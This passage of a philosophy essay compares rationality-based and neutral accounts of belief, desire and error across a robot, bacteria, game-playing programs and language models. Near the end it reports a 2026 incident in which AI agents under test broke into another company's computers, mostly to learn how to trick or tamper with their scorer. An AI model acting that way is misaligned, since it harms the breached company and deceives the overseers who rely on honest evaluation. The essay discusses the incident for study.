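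They recommend replacing normativism with descriptions of what people compute when they think, and they offer theories of hypothetical thinking and of "if" as examples. Several psychologists and philosophers replied in the same journal, and *Open Peer Commentary*, a Middlebury course page, summarises some of the replies. Vittorio Girotto said that there is often only one relevant norm, and that norms give people guidance. Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford argued that normative theories help to generate good descriptive ones. Ulrike Hahn defended norms as tools for interpreting and predicting behaviour.

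Elqayam and Evans could accept most of this. A psychologist may suppose that people follow a rule from probability theory, then test whether they do. She is using the rule to sort cases without telling anyone what to do, as the doctor in Schroeder's argument uses the fairground's height limit. If the rule predicts badly, she can replace it. Someone who wants to teach people to reason better needs a standard of better reasoning, but that is a separate task from describing how they reason now.

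*Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011) raises the more fundamental objection that reasoning is a competence, and competence is itself a normative concept. When we say that Ana *can* add, we treat some of her answers as displays of her ability and others as slips. It seems we can't tell them apart without knowing which answers are right.

A neutral theorist can specify an ability by the conditions in which a person displays it. Suppose Ana forgets to carry when she adds in a hurry, but not when she has time and a pencil. We can describe both facts and explain them by a procedure that needs more memory than she can spare when she hurries. Saying that this procedure produces sums identifies a mathematical function without praising her for computing it. If she forgot to carry even in the best conditions, we would describe a different procedure. A norm would enter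 the theory if we could choose the "best conditions" only by looking for those in which she gets the right answers. Psychologists sometimes do choose them that way, and in those cases it is fair to object that the theory isn't neutral.

### Who chooses the variables?

All these descriptions depend on their makers' choices. Tekülve and Schöner gave their robot fields for hue and height but none for weight, and they decided what it would desire. Beim Graben stresses that an observer always selects the context that makes a higher level of description possible. It may seem that we have only moved the norms from the robot to its designers.

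Scientists ought to choose variables that help them explain and predict, and they can be criticised for choosing badly. But these norms apply to the scientists rather than to the systems they describe. A cartographer's decision to show roads and leave out trees can be better or worse, but that doesn't make the roads subject to any norm.

Labels are a more serious risk. If we call a node "the desire for purple", we naturally conclude when it goes off that the robot has got what it wanted. We can test for this by replacing every label with a number. Suppose the intention becomes node 17 and its detector becomes node 18. The equations still imply that node 17 goes off soon after node 18 comes on, but not that the robot has got what it wanted. To conclude that, we would first have to show that node 17 was about the colour of the cube, a step the label concealed.

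The choice of parameters can hide a judgement in the same way. The robot gives up an attempt if it has not registered success within a time limit set by its designers. A longer limit would make the robot more persistent, and a shorter one would make it waste less time on hopeless searches. If we call a limit *too short*, we are judging the robot by some purpose, perhaps ours. When we describe an animal, we don't set a limit, but we can measure how long the animal searches before it gives up. We can use that number whether or not a different one would have served the animal better.

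This kind of description can explain a mistake that infants make. Barandiaran and Rama use it as a case study in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, as part of an account that covers both normativity and error. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, where the baby finds it, and then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a short delay, many babies reach for A. A field can behave the same way. Suppose that the earlier searches leave a lasting input of 1 at A, and that seeing the toy go to B gives B an input of 1.8, which fades to 0.4 during the delay. When the experimenter lets the baby reach, both places get a further 1.5, and a peak forms at the first place to exceed 2. Without the delay, B has 3.3 and A has 2.5, so the peak should form at B. After the delay, B has only 1.9 and A still has 2.5, so the peak forms at A and the baby reaches there.

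This explains why the baby reaches where it does, and why waiting matters, without assuming that the baby reasons well or badly. "Mistake" here means only that the baby reached to A when the toy was at B. We can't tell from the numbers whether the baby also *believed* that the toy was at A.

### What makes the detector right or wrong?

The robot's detector raises the same question about success. Suppose the robot wants a purple cube and has a blue one in front of it, but a red lamp makes the cube look purple to the camera. The detector comes on, the intention ends, and the robot drives away. We would like to say that the robot mistook the blue cube for a purple one. The table shows the four possible cases.

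| The cube is | The detector is | What the robot does | How we would like to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | On | Stops | It has succeeded and has registered this |
| Purple | Off | Continues | It has succeeded without registering it |
| Blue | On | Stops | It has failed but has registered success |
| Blue | Off | Continues | It has not yet succeeded |

The equations account for the second and third columns. To give the descriptions in the last column, we also need to know that the detector is about the cube's *colour*, not the camera's signal. If it is about the signal, it was correct under the red lamp, because the camera sent the signal that purple things produce.

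Tekülve and Schöner hold that the connections that carry input from the senses to a field, or from the field to the motors, determine what the field represents. They say that a perceptual state may be "in error" when it remains stable although its content no longer matches the world. This covers the dog that has gone behind the wall, but not the lamp, where the state was wrong from the start. The disjunction problem also returns, because the connections run from the cube through the light and the camera to the field, and we can't tell from the connections alone which of these the field is about.

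Their account of belief has a similar gap. They write that a belief's own activation represents its condition of satisfaction. This can't mean that activation makes a belief true, because they clearly allow the robot to have false beliefs. They say that learned connections make a belief match the world, and that when an active belief fails to match what happens, it ends and the robot learns a new one. So a belief's truth depends on the actual rules of colour, and its activation shows only that the robot is relying on it.

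Adding a second detector would help up to a point. The robot could look at the cube again in daylight and resume painting if the cube is blue. If it did this under many kinds of light, and also rejected cubes covered with purple film, it would be harder to say that its goal was only a certain camera signal. The goal of "a purple cube" would fit everything it did, while no single signal would. But each check relies on another detector, and we can ask what makes that detector right. If something fooled every detector at once, the robot would behave exactly as if it had succeeded.

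A theory of content has to stop this regress, and existing theories of error could be added to the equations. Millikan would ask what the signal had to coincide with when it helped the robot's ancestors, if the robot had any. Fodor would ask whether blue cubes under red lamps set off the detector only because purple cubes do. For the robot, one could also simply answer that its designers meant the field to stand for colour, but that gives it only derived intentionality.

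None of these additions requires the robot to be rational, and most of their defenders think that none implies an "ought". But the choice between them affects what the dynamics describe. On one theory the robot under the lamp failed, and on another it may have succeeded, even though the activity in its nodes was the same. The mathematics alone replaces only the part of the vocabulary of right and wrong that concerns how states persist, compete and end. Truth and satisfaction still depend on what the states are about.

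## What does the neutral description gain and lose for organisms and artificial systems?

Tekülve and Schöner built their robot to fit a theory of intentional states, so we can't conclude much from its fit. Bacteria, game-playing programs and language models are better test cases, because nobody made them to illustrate that theory. For each, we can compare a neutral account with a rationality-based one, such as Davidson's or Dennett's.

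### A bacterium that swims towards food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When its motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forwards in a roughly straight "run", which typically lasts about a second. When a motor turns clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, mostly random direction. Although the bacterium can't steer towards food, it gets there because it tumbles less often while the concentration of food around it is rising.

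Suppose the bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds on average when it heads towards the food and 1 second when it heads away. Each run then takes it, on average, 30 micrometres closer or 20 micrometres further away, so it drifts towards the food even though it chooses none of its turns.

To detect that the concentration is rising, the bacterium has to compare the present with the recent past. It does this with a chemical memory:

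1. When receptors on its surface bind an attractive substance such as aspartate, they make an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA normally activates a small protein that drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. So when CheA is less active, the bacterium tumbles less.
3. Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. After a while the bacterium tumbles as often as before, even if there is still plenty of aspartate.

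The number of methyl groups therefore reflects how much aspartate there has been recently. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed the effect of this memory by suddenly mixing bacteria of a related species into a stronger solution of an attractant. The solution was equally strong everywhere, so no direction was better than any other. The bacteria nevertheless swam smoothly for a while before returning to their usual tumbling.

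This chemistry gives us a state that outlasts its cause, laws for how it changes, and a link to behaviour, but no notion of error. Bacteria also swim towards some substances they can't digest, and we can ask whether this is a mistake. Millikan would probably say that the signal means food and is false, and Neander that it correctly represents the substance. As with the frog, we need a theory of content to decide between them.

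On a rationality-based account, the bacterium wants food and uses a good method for a creature too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends. This correctly predicts where bacteria will gather. It helps less with Macnab and Koshland's experiment, in which swimming straight on achieved nothing. We could add that the bacteria falsely believed their surroundings were still improving, but to predict how long that belief would last, we would have to consider the methyl groups again.

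### Does the bacterium pass Bennett's test?

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett develops his remark about the vervet monkey into a test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, and this one physical generalisation covers everything the thermostat does. Bennett concludes that a description of the thermostat as wanting the room to be at 68 degrees, and doing what it thinks will bring this about, is "false and should be rejected". He would say the same of a chameleon if one simple mechanism linked a fly's position to the movement of the chameleon's tongue.

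Most mammals pass the test easily. An animal may run, dig, climb or keep still to get food, and many different sights, smells and sounds may prompt it to do so. These prompts have nothing in common physically and belong together only because each is evidence that something the animal can do will lead to food. Bennett says passing is a matter of degree, and that in intermediate cases talk of beliefs and desires is "permissible but not very good".

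The bacterium has different receptors for different substances, but Bennett counts inputs as being of one kind if they affect the creature in one way, however different they seem to us. All these receptors act on CheA, and the only thing that changes is how often the bacterium tumbles. We can cover all of this by saying that it tumbles less when CheA becomes less active, so the bacterium fails, as the thermostat does. It also has separate mechanisms that get it energy. For example, it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose, which it uses first, is scarce. Counting a handful of such mechanisms might make the bacterium an intermediate case, but "it does what it thinks will get it energy" would still unite very little.

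Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could really be trying to catch them. Bennett answers that few people have a strong intuition that it could, and he may be right. But his own argument shows only that we don't need the intentional description where one physical generalisation already groups the events, not that the description is false. That is a good reason to stop using it, but two descriptions of the same events can both be true even if we need only one.

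Bennett's test also gives different results from the neutral theories of content. Millikan can say that a chameleon's signal means food even if only one mechanism is involved, because her theory doesn't count mechanisms, but Bennett would reject that description. His test doesn't rely on rationality in Davidson's sense, since a creature could pass it while holding many contradictory beliefs. It does require that the creature usually does what it believes will get it what it wants.

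Bennett sets aside what he calls "cognitive dynamics", in which something an animal perceives now can change what it does later without any immediate effect. He says that describing this with input-output rules would take an astronomical number of them, which is why we posit inner states. The bacterium's methyl groups are a very simple example of such a state. A neutral theory of dynamics covers what Bennett leaves out, but its equations don't give a reason, as his test does, for using words like "want" for some systems and not others.

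### A program that sorts pictures and a program that plays games

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022), Patrick Butlin looks for the most basic difference between agents and non-agents. He starts from Dretske's view that a creature acts when it has learned to do something because one of its internal states indicates a feature of its surroundings. For example, a bird that gets tasty food by pecking at red pellets learns to peck when its visual system indicates that one is in front of it.

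Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's conditions. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given picture, then uses the correct answer to adjust its internal connections. It develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, and although it has a function, as a heart does, it does not have a goal.

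He contrasts it with a program called DQN, which learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Nobody tells such a program which move was correct. It observes only what happens next and how many points it gets, and its moves affect what it will face afterwards. It therefore has to learn that a move which earns nothing now may lead to points later. Suppose a door on the left of the screen leads to a room with a lever worth 10 points, while a coin on the right is worth 1 point and leads nowhere. The program starts by estimating the value of every move at 0, and after each move it shifts its estimate halfway towards what it has just found:

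1. It wanders into the room, pulls the lever and gets 10 points. Its estimate for pulling the lever rises from 0 to 5.
2. Next time it goes through the door, it gets no points, but it arrives somewhere with a move it now values at 5. It counts later points at 90% of their value, so it has found 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its estimate for going through the door rises to 2.25.
3. The estimate for taking the coin can never rise above 1. From now on the program prefers the door.

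The program goes through the door because doing so leads to points later, and for Butlin this is what it takes to have a goal. He counts a system as an agent if and only if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that takes account of how its outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of reward over a whole period of interaction.

Butlin calls the activity of agents "norm-governed", but he says he uses "norm" very broadly, for any standard of success that isn't arbitrary. We can translate his claim as we did claims about biological functions: the program now makes moves of this kind because such moves led to more points in the past. This doesn't imply that it ought to make them, and a program that had learned to defraud pensioners would have a goal in the same sense.

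The account also does not require a minimum level of rationality. A program at the start of its training moves at random, and Butlin says it becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. It might learn badly and end up with a poor strategy, but it would still be pursuing points. The bacterium probably has functions but no goals on this account, because its memory affects how often it tumbles without changing how it responds to food in future. Butlin leaves such biological cases for later work.

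On Butlin's account, a program that chooses between two bakeries every morning and learns which has the better bread isn't an agent, because its choice today doesn't affect the options it will have tomorrow. This seems odd, since many of us would say that a program that tries both and settles on the better one has at least a simple goal. Butlin could answer that the program, like AlexNet, has learned only which output gets the best immediate result.

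The two kinds of account disagree most clearly about copies. Suppose we record every move of a trained DQN and train a second program, in the way AlexNet was trained, to make the same moves. Dennett's strategy works equally well on both programs, so he would have to say that both want points or that neither does. Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because the copy's training was not sensitive to the consequences of moves. If we changed the rules of the game and let each program keep learning in its own way, only the original would adjust to the new rewards. But if neither learned anything more, they would differ only in their pasts. Anyone who thought that Ana's replica had real beliefs as soon as she appeared will probably say that the copy has a goal.

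### Are a language model's answers coherent enough to be beliefs?

A language model calculates the probability that each word or part of a word comes next in a text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to such models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Their test, like Dennett's, is whether we can predict a system's actions well by treating it as rational.

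Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite other researchers' findings as reasons for doubt. Models act inconsistently when the same problem is framed differently, their stated confidence doesn't match what they do, and the probabilities they give break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder point out that people do all of this too, so they ask how much of a model's behaviour we can predict from a single number for the strength of its belief.

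Researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf in a game of deduction, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. Some required the model to estimate a probability, and others required a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers then inferred the strength of the model's belief from some of its answers and used that to predict its other answers.

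For this to mean anything, they had to restrict how a belief could affect an answer. If we allow any connection, a single number can encode any behaviour, just as any values fit Tom's choice of tea if we can pick any planner for him. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the more strongly a model believes the patient is ill, the more likely it is to order the test. In one version of their method, the odds that the model orders the test depend on how far its belief is above the threshold in its instructions. Suppose its degree of belief that the patient is ill is 1/2, or odds of 1 to 1, and its instructions are to order the test if the probability is above 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. Its odds are then twice the threshold. A very noisy model might order the test with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. A more decisive model's odds might be the fourth power of this ratio, which is 16 to 1, or 94%.

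The most capable models' answers were highly predictable. When Smolin and Wilder predicted some of a model's answers from the others, they usually ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%. For the best models, asking for a probability gave Smolin and Wilder more than 90% of the predictive power they got from all the other answers together. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

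Interpretationists can take this as good evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least about questions like these. The evidence concerns coherence rather than truth, since a model that was wrong about every patient could still pass. It also provides very little evidence about goals, because Smolin and Wilder's instructions specified what counted as a good result. A model could score well by following them, without wanting anything for the patient.

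Weaker models show how the two kinds of account differ. Smolin and Wilder stated the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, the relative harm of two kinds of error, and a bet. For example, if missing an illness is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the model should order the test when the probability of illness is above 1/3. At the same threshold, it should accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to bet than to make the same choice under another description. Yet their choices under all three descriptions still varied with the same underlying number.

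Smolin and Wilder write in one place that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not ones that work like probabilities, and in another that early models are not necessarily worth viewing this way. On the rationality-based account, it is important to decide whether these models have beliefs, but there is no obvious place to draw the line. With a neutral account, we can say that the model has a state that varies with the evidence and influences its decisions, and that the size of this influence depends on the wording. This covers everything the experiment found and leaves open whether to call the state a belief.

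It is also unclear who would have the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason in writing about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Two conversations with the same model can therefore produce different views. We could attribute beliefs to each conversation, to the model as a whole, or to both.

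### Looking inside for beliefs

Researchers have evidence beyond a model's behaviour, because they can inspect and alter its internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that they should aim to interpret these states as attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Ideally, he says, they could log everything a system believes and wants as it works. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be largely accurate, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers.

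The last of these standards is purely causal. The first two are closer to Davidson's view, and a neutral theorist might ask why a state must be accurate or coherent to be a belief. Perhaps accuracy only helps us identify beliefs, as density helps an assayer identify gold.

A simpler method is to list the causes and effects that common sense assigns to beliefs, desires and intentions, and look for states with those causes and effects. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that "ecological worries" undermine this method in central cases. As its title suggests, we can't interpret what goes on inside a model without studying how the model behaves. Similarly, the code of Alice's poker program would help us only if we knew what its variables tracked.

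In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy the key conditions of informational, causal, structural and biological theories of representation. They treat it as a separate question whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. This separation is useful for a neutral account because a model could represent a great deal without having any desires.

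Language agents, which add a written memory and a planning routine to a language model, may provide stronger evidence of goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one that arranged a Valentine's Day party. Over a day it had many conversations, which had little in common except that they helped bring the party about. By Bennett's test, this is a good reason to say that the agent had the party as a goal, because we would struggle to find a physical description that covered just those conversations. *AI Wellbeing* also suggests that the agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory. We could test this by deleting the sentence about the party and seeing whether the agent stopped inviting people.

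But these sentences are in English, and perhaps they mean something only to us. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, which language models plausibly lack. Hattiangadi is also a leading critic of the view that meaning implies an "ought", so doubting that a model means anything clearly doesn't require relying on norms. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new sentences from a model can inherit their meaning from human writing. They think this idea faces a challenge when a model refers to something in a new way, for example by inventing a name, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its meaning. One reply is that the model has intentions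 of its own. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can easily accept this, since on their view even very simple creatures can have attitudes.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model can't be morally responsible for what it produces. The main steps are these:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something is morally responsible.
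2. To commit itself, an agent must have original intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models can do neither.
4. So they are not morally responsible.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3, and a random number then selects "no". Keshet argues that the model didn't choose "no", even though "yes" was also possible, because randomness makes the answer unpredictable but doesn't make it the model's own. He says the same of models that generate several lines of reasoning and select one by its probability, its consistency or a score, since they don't recognise anything as a reason.

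Picking at random isn't choosing, but a system that picks at random may still have goals. The process that sets the probabilities may be directed at something even if the final pick is random. For example, a game-playing program that makes the best move 90% of the time and a random one otherwise is still playing to win.

Keshet's third premise therefore has to rest on other grounds. One is that models learn only to predict the next word in human texts, without using any of their own output. This is a fair description of the first stage of training, and Butlin gave a similar reason in 2022 for denying that models with only this training are agents. However, Butlin also mentions InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning. In such training, a model learns from the results of its own outputs, and each word it produces affects what it has to continue from. By Butlin's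 definition, it could come to have goals, whether or not it has commitments.

Keshet also compares models with a thermometer, which he says malfunctions when its reading is wrong but is never mistaken. This treats being wrong as a malfunction, but we distinguished the two in the case of the frog. A thermometer with a match held under it in a cold room will give a wrong reading for the room, although nothing in it is broken. We may still deny that the thermometer is mistaken, because its reading gets its meaning from us. But then we need to know whether a model's states also get their meaning from us, which the comparison was supposed to help us answer.

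His conclusion about responsibility may still be true. Being answerable for one's actions plausibly requires more than having goals, and a neutral account is consistent with that.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that they did so to steal solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, then examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Finding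 solutions was a less common reason. A rationality-based account supports this finding only if the attack makes sense given that aim and the agents' beliefs about the scorer, including false ones. A neutral account instead requires evidence that the aim they wrote down influenced what they did. Researchers could look for such evidence by testing whether similar agents are less likely to attack when given a full description of the scorer.

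### Predicting what a system will do next

We often predict what a system will do by assuming it is rational when we have no idea how it works. If we know only that a fox wants a rabbit, we can predict that it will go after the rabbit somehow. A neutral theorist who has recorded how the fox responded to scents and sounds seems unable to predict what it will do when it sees a rabbit's reflection in a pond.

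But Bennett shows that this kind of prediction can rest on something other than rationality. He imagines a man who hates about forty American cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are all the cities he knows that have a certain system of local government. This gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. Likewise, if it were only a coincidence that an animal had many ways of catching rabbits, we couldn't predict that it would have another. Bennett says that natural selection or learning would justify the prediction. If natural selection preserved the fox's known methods because they caught rabbits, it has probably preserved others for the same reason. If the fox can learn from experience, it has probably picked up further methods. Both are facts about how the fox came to be as it is, and a neutral account can use them.

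Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict a model's decisions under descriptions, or in subject areas, that they had not used to fit their equations. They assumed that the model would respond to a bet or a set of costs as a rational agent would, using the probability threshold implied by that bet or those costs. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. So assuming rationality saves work where the assumption is roughly true, and a neutral theorist can adopt it as a hypothesis about those models. We have to study the other models individually.

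### Is it failing or aiming at something else?

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability, then turns down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. On average the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The model may be incoherent or risk-averse. Smolin and Wilder explicitly leave open whether such behaviour is irrational.

An interpreter who tries to make the model as rational as possible will say that it refused the bet because it dislikes risk. That explanation may be wrong, so it would be better to test it by offering the model a choice between one point for certain and a gamble worth slightly more on average. If the model takes the gamble, a general dislike of risk doesn't explain why it refused the bet.

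We also need to distinguish a system that doesn't want to do something from one that can't. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions, then work out how well it could perform a task with those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually performs. If it does much worse, it may not have been aiming at the task. The method assumes that the system was trying during the first measurement, since otherwise it would seem less able than it is. This assumption is much narrower than general rationality, and we can check it by giving the system a different incentive to do well.

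Bennett's more general rule is to ascribe the simplest aim that fits all the occasions on which the behaviour occurs. When a monkey gives its leopard call, it might want the others to believe that there is a leopard, or just to climb a tree. Calling when they are all in trees already wouldn't show that it is concerned with what they believe, because it might simply want them to be in a tree and stay there, which is a less demanding aim. We would be entitled to say that it was trying to change the others' beliefs only if no such simpler aim fitted all its calls. The rule makes no use of rationality, though Bennett admits that he hasn't defined what makes one aim simpler than another.

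### What we do besides predicting

If Ana promises to bring milk and comes back without any, her neighbour revises his predictions about her, but he also asks her why, and he may blame her or accept her excuse. Fernandez Castro (2017), in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, defends what he calls the regulative view, on which such responses are the main point of everyday psychology. Victoria McGeer, Tadeusz Zawidzki and Kristin Andrews have developed versions of this view. They hold that we talk about beliefs and desires more to get one another to behave in ways that others can understand than to detect what is in people's heads.

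On this view, we predict most behaviour without thinking about anyone's beliefs. We expect people to follow local customs and their own habits, or we rely on stereotypes. We can predict that a neighbour will be home at four because he always is, without knowing why. We talk about beliefs and desires mainly when somebody does something unexpected, because then we want a justification or an excuse.

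The regulative view differs from Dennett's on how we respond when people behave irrationally. Dennett says we then switch to the design stance. Fernandez Castro replies that if a friend behaves badly at a formal event, we ask her what she is doing, urge her to stop or tell her off. In doing so, we still treat her as someone who has reasons. The norms involved are also much more varied than those of rationality and include manners, roles and local customs.

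If this is right, when we say that Ana believes the shop is open, we are partly holding her to that belief, and a purely neutral description would leave this out. If she then tells a visitor that the shop is closed, we expect her to explain herself. A neutral description can report that her neighbours expect an explanation, that they complain when she doesn't give one, and that their complaints make her more consistent. This last point is valuable because it causally explains why people are as coherent as they are. But reporting a complaint is different from making one, so someone who only ever described Ana would not be holding her responsible for anything.

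It doesn't follow that believing something *consists* in being answerable for it. Holding people answerable for their beliefs seems to depend on their having beliefs, since we can't get Ana to correct her belief unless she has one. Infants and foxes also seem to have beliefs, though nobody asks them to account for them. Defenders of the regulative view could reply that our practice of asking for reasons shapes human beliefs so thoroughly that they are quite unlike a fox's. That is a claim about how people develop, which we could investigate by comparing children at different ages.

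The loss is more noticeable with artificial systems. People don't criticise a bacterium for swimming towards something it can't digest, but they do tell a language model that it has contradicted itself, and it often revises its answer. Its developers also train it to respond in ways that users find acceptable. This resembles the regulation that McGeer describes, except that the model may have nothing at stake and nobody has settled whether it can be accountable for what it did. A rationality-based account doesn't settle this either. It might show that the model's statements are inconsistent, but whether to blame the model, its developers or the user is a moral and legal question. We would need norms to answer it even with a complete neutral description of the model, and Keshet's argument is one attempt to identify those norms.

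The table compares what each account offers and what it needs.

| | Rationality-based account | Neutral account |
|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary for all systems | Covers systems whose behaviour largely makes sense, so weak models and some organisms are doubtful cases | Covers bacteria, machines and people, but needs a theory of content to say which of their states are about anything |
| Threshold of rationality | Has to say how much coherence is enough | Needs no threshold |
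| Incoherent agents | Treats their errors as exceptions, or denies that they have beliefs | Describes their errors like any other pattern |
| Prediction in new situations | Quick, and accurate where the system is coherent | Needs to know how the system works, or what it evolved or learned to do |
| Telling error from a different aim | Favours the aim that makes the behaviour sensible, which may be wrong | Needs further experiments and a theory of content |
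| Criticism and responsibility | Supplies a standard of coherence, but not a theory of blame | Describes how people criticise one another, but supplies no standard for doing it |
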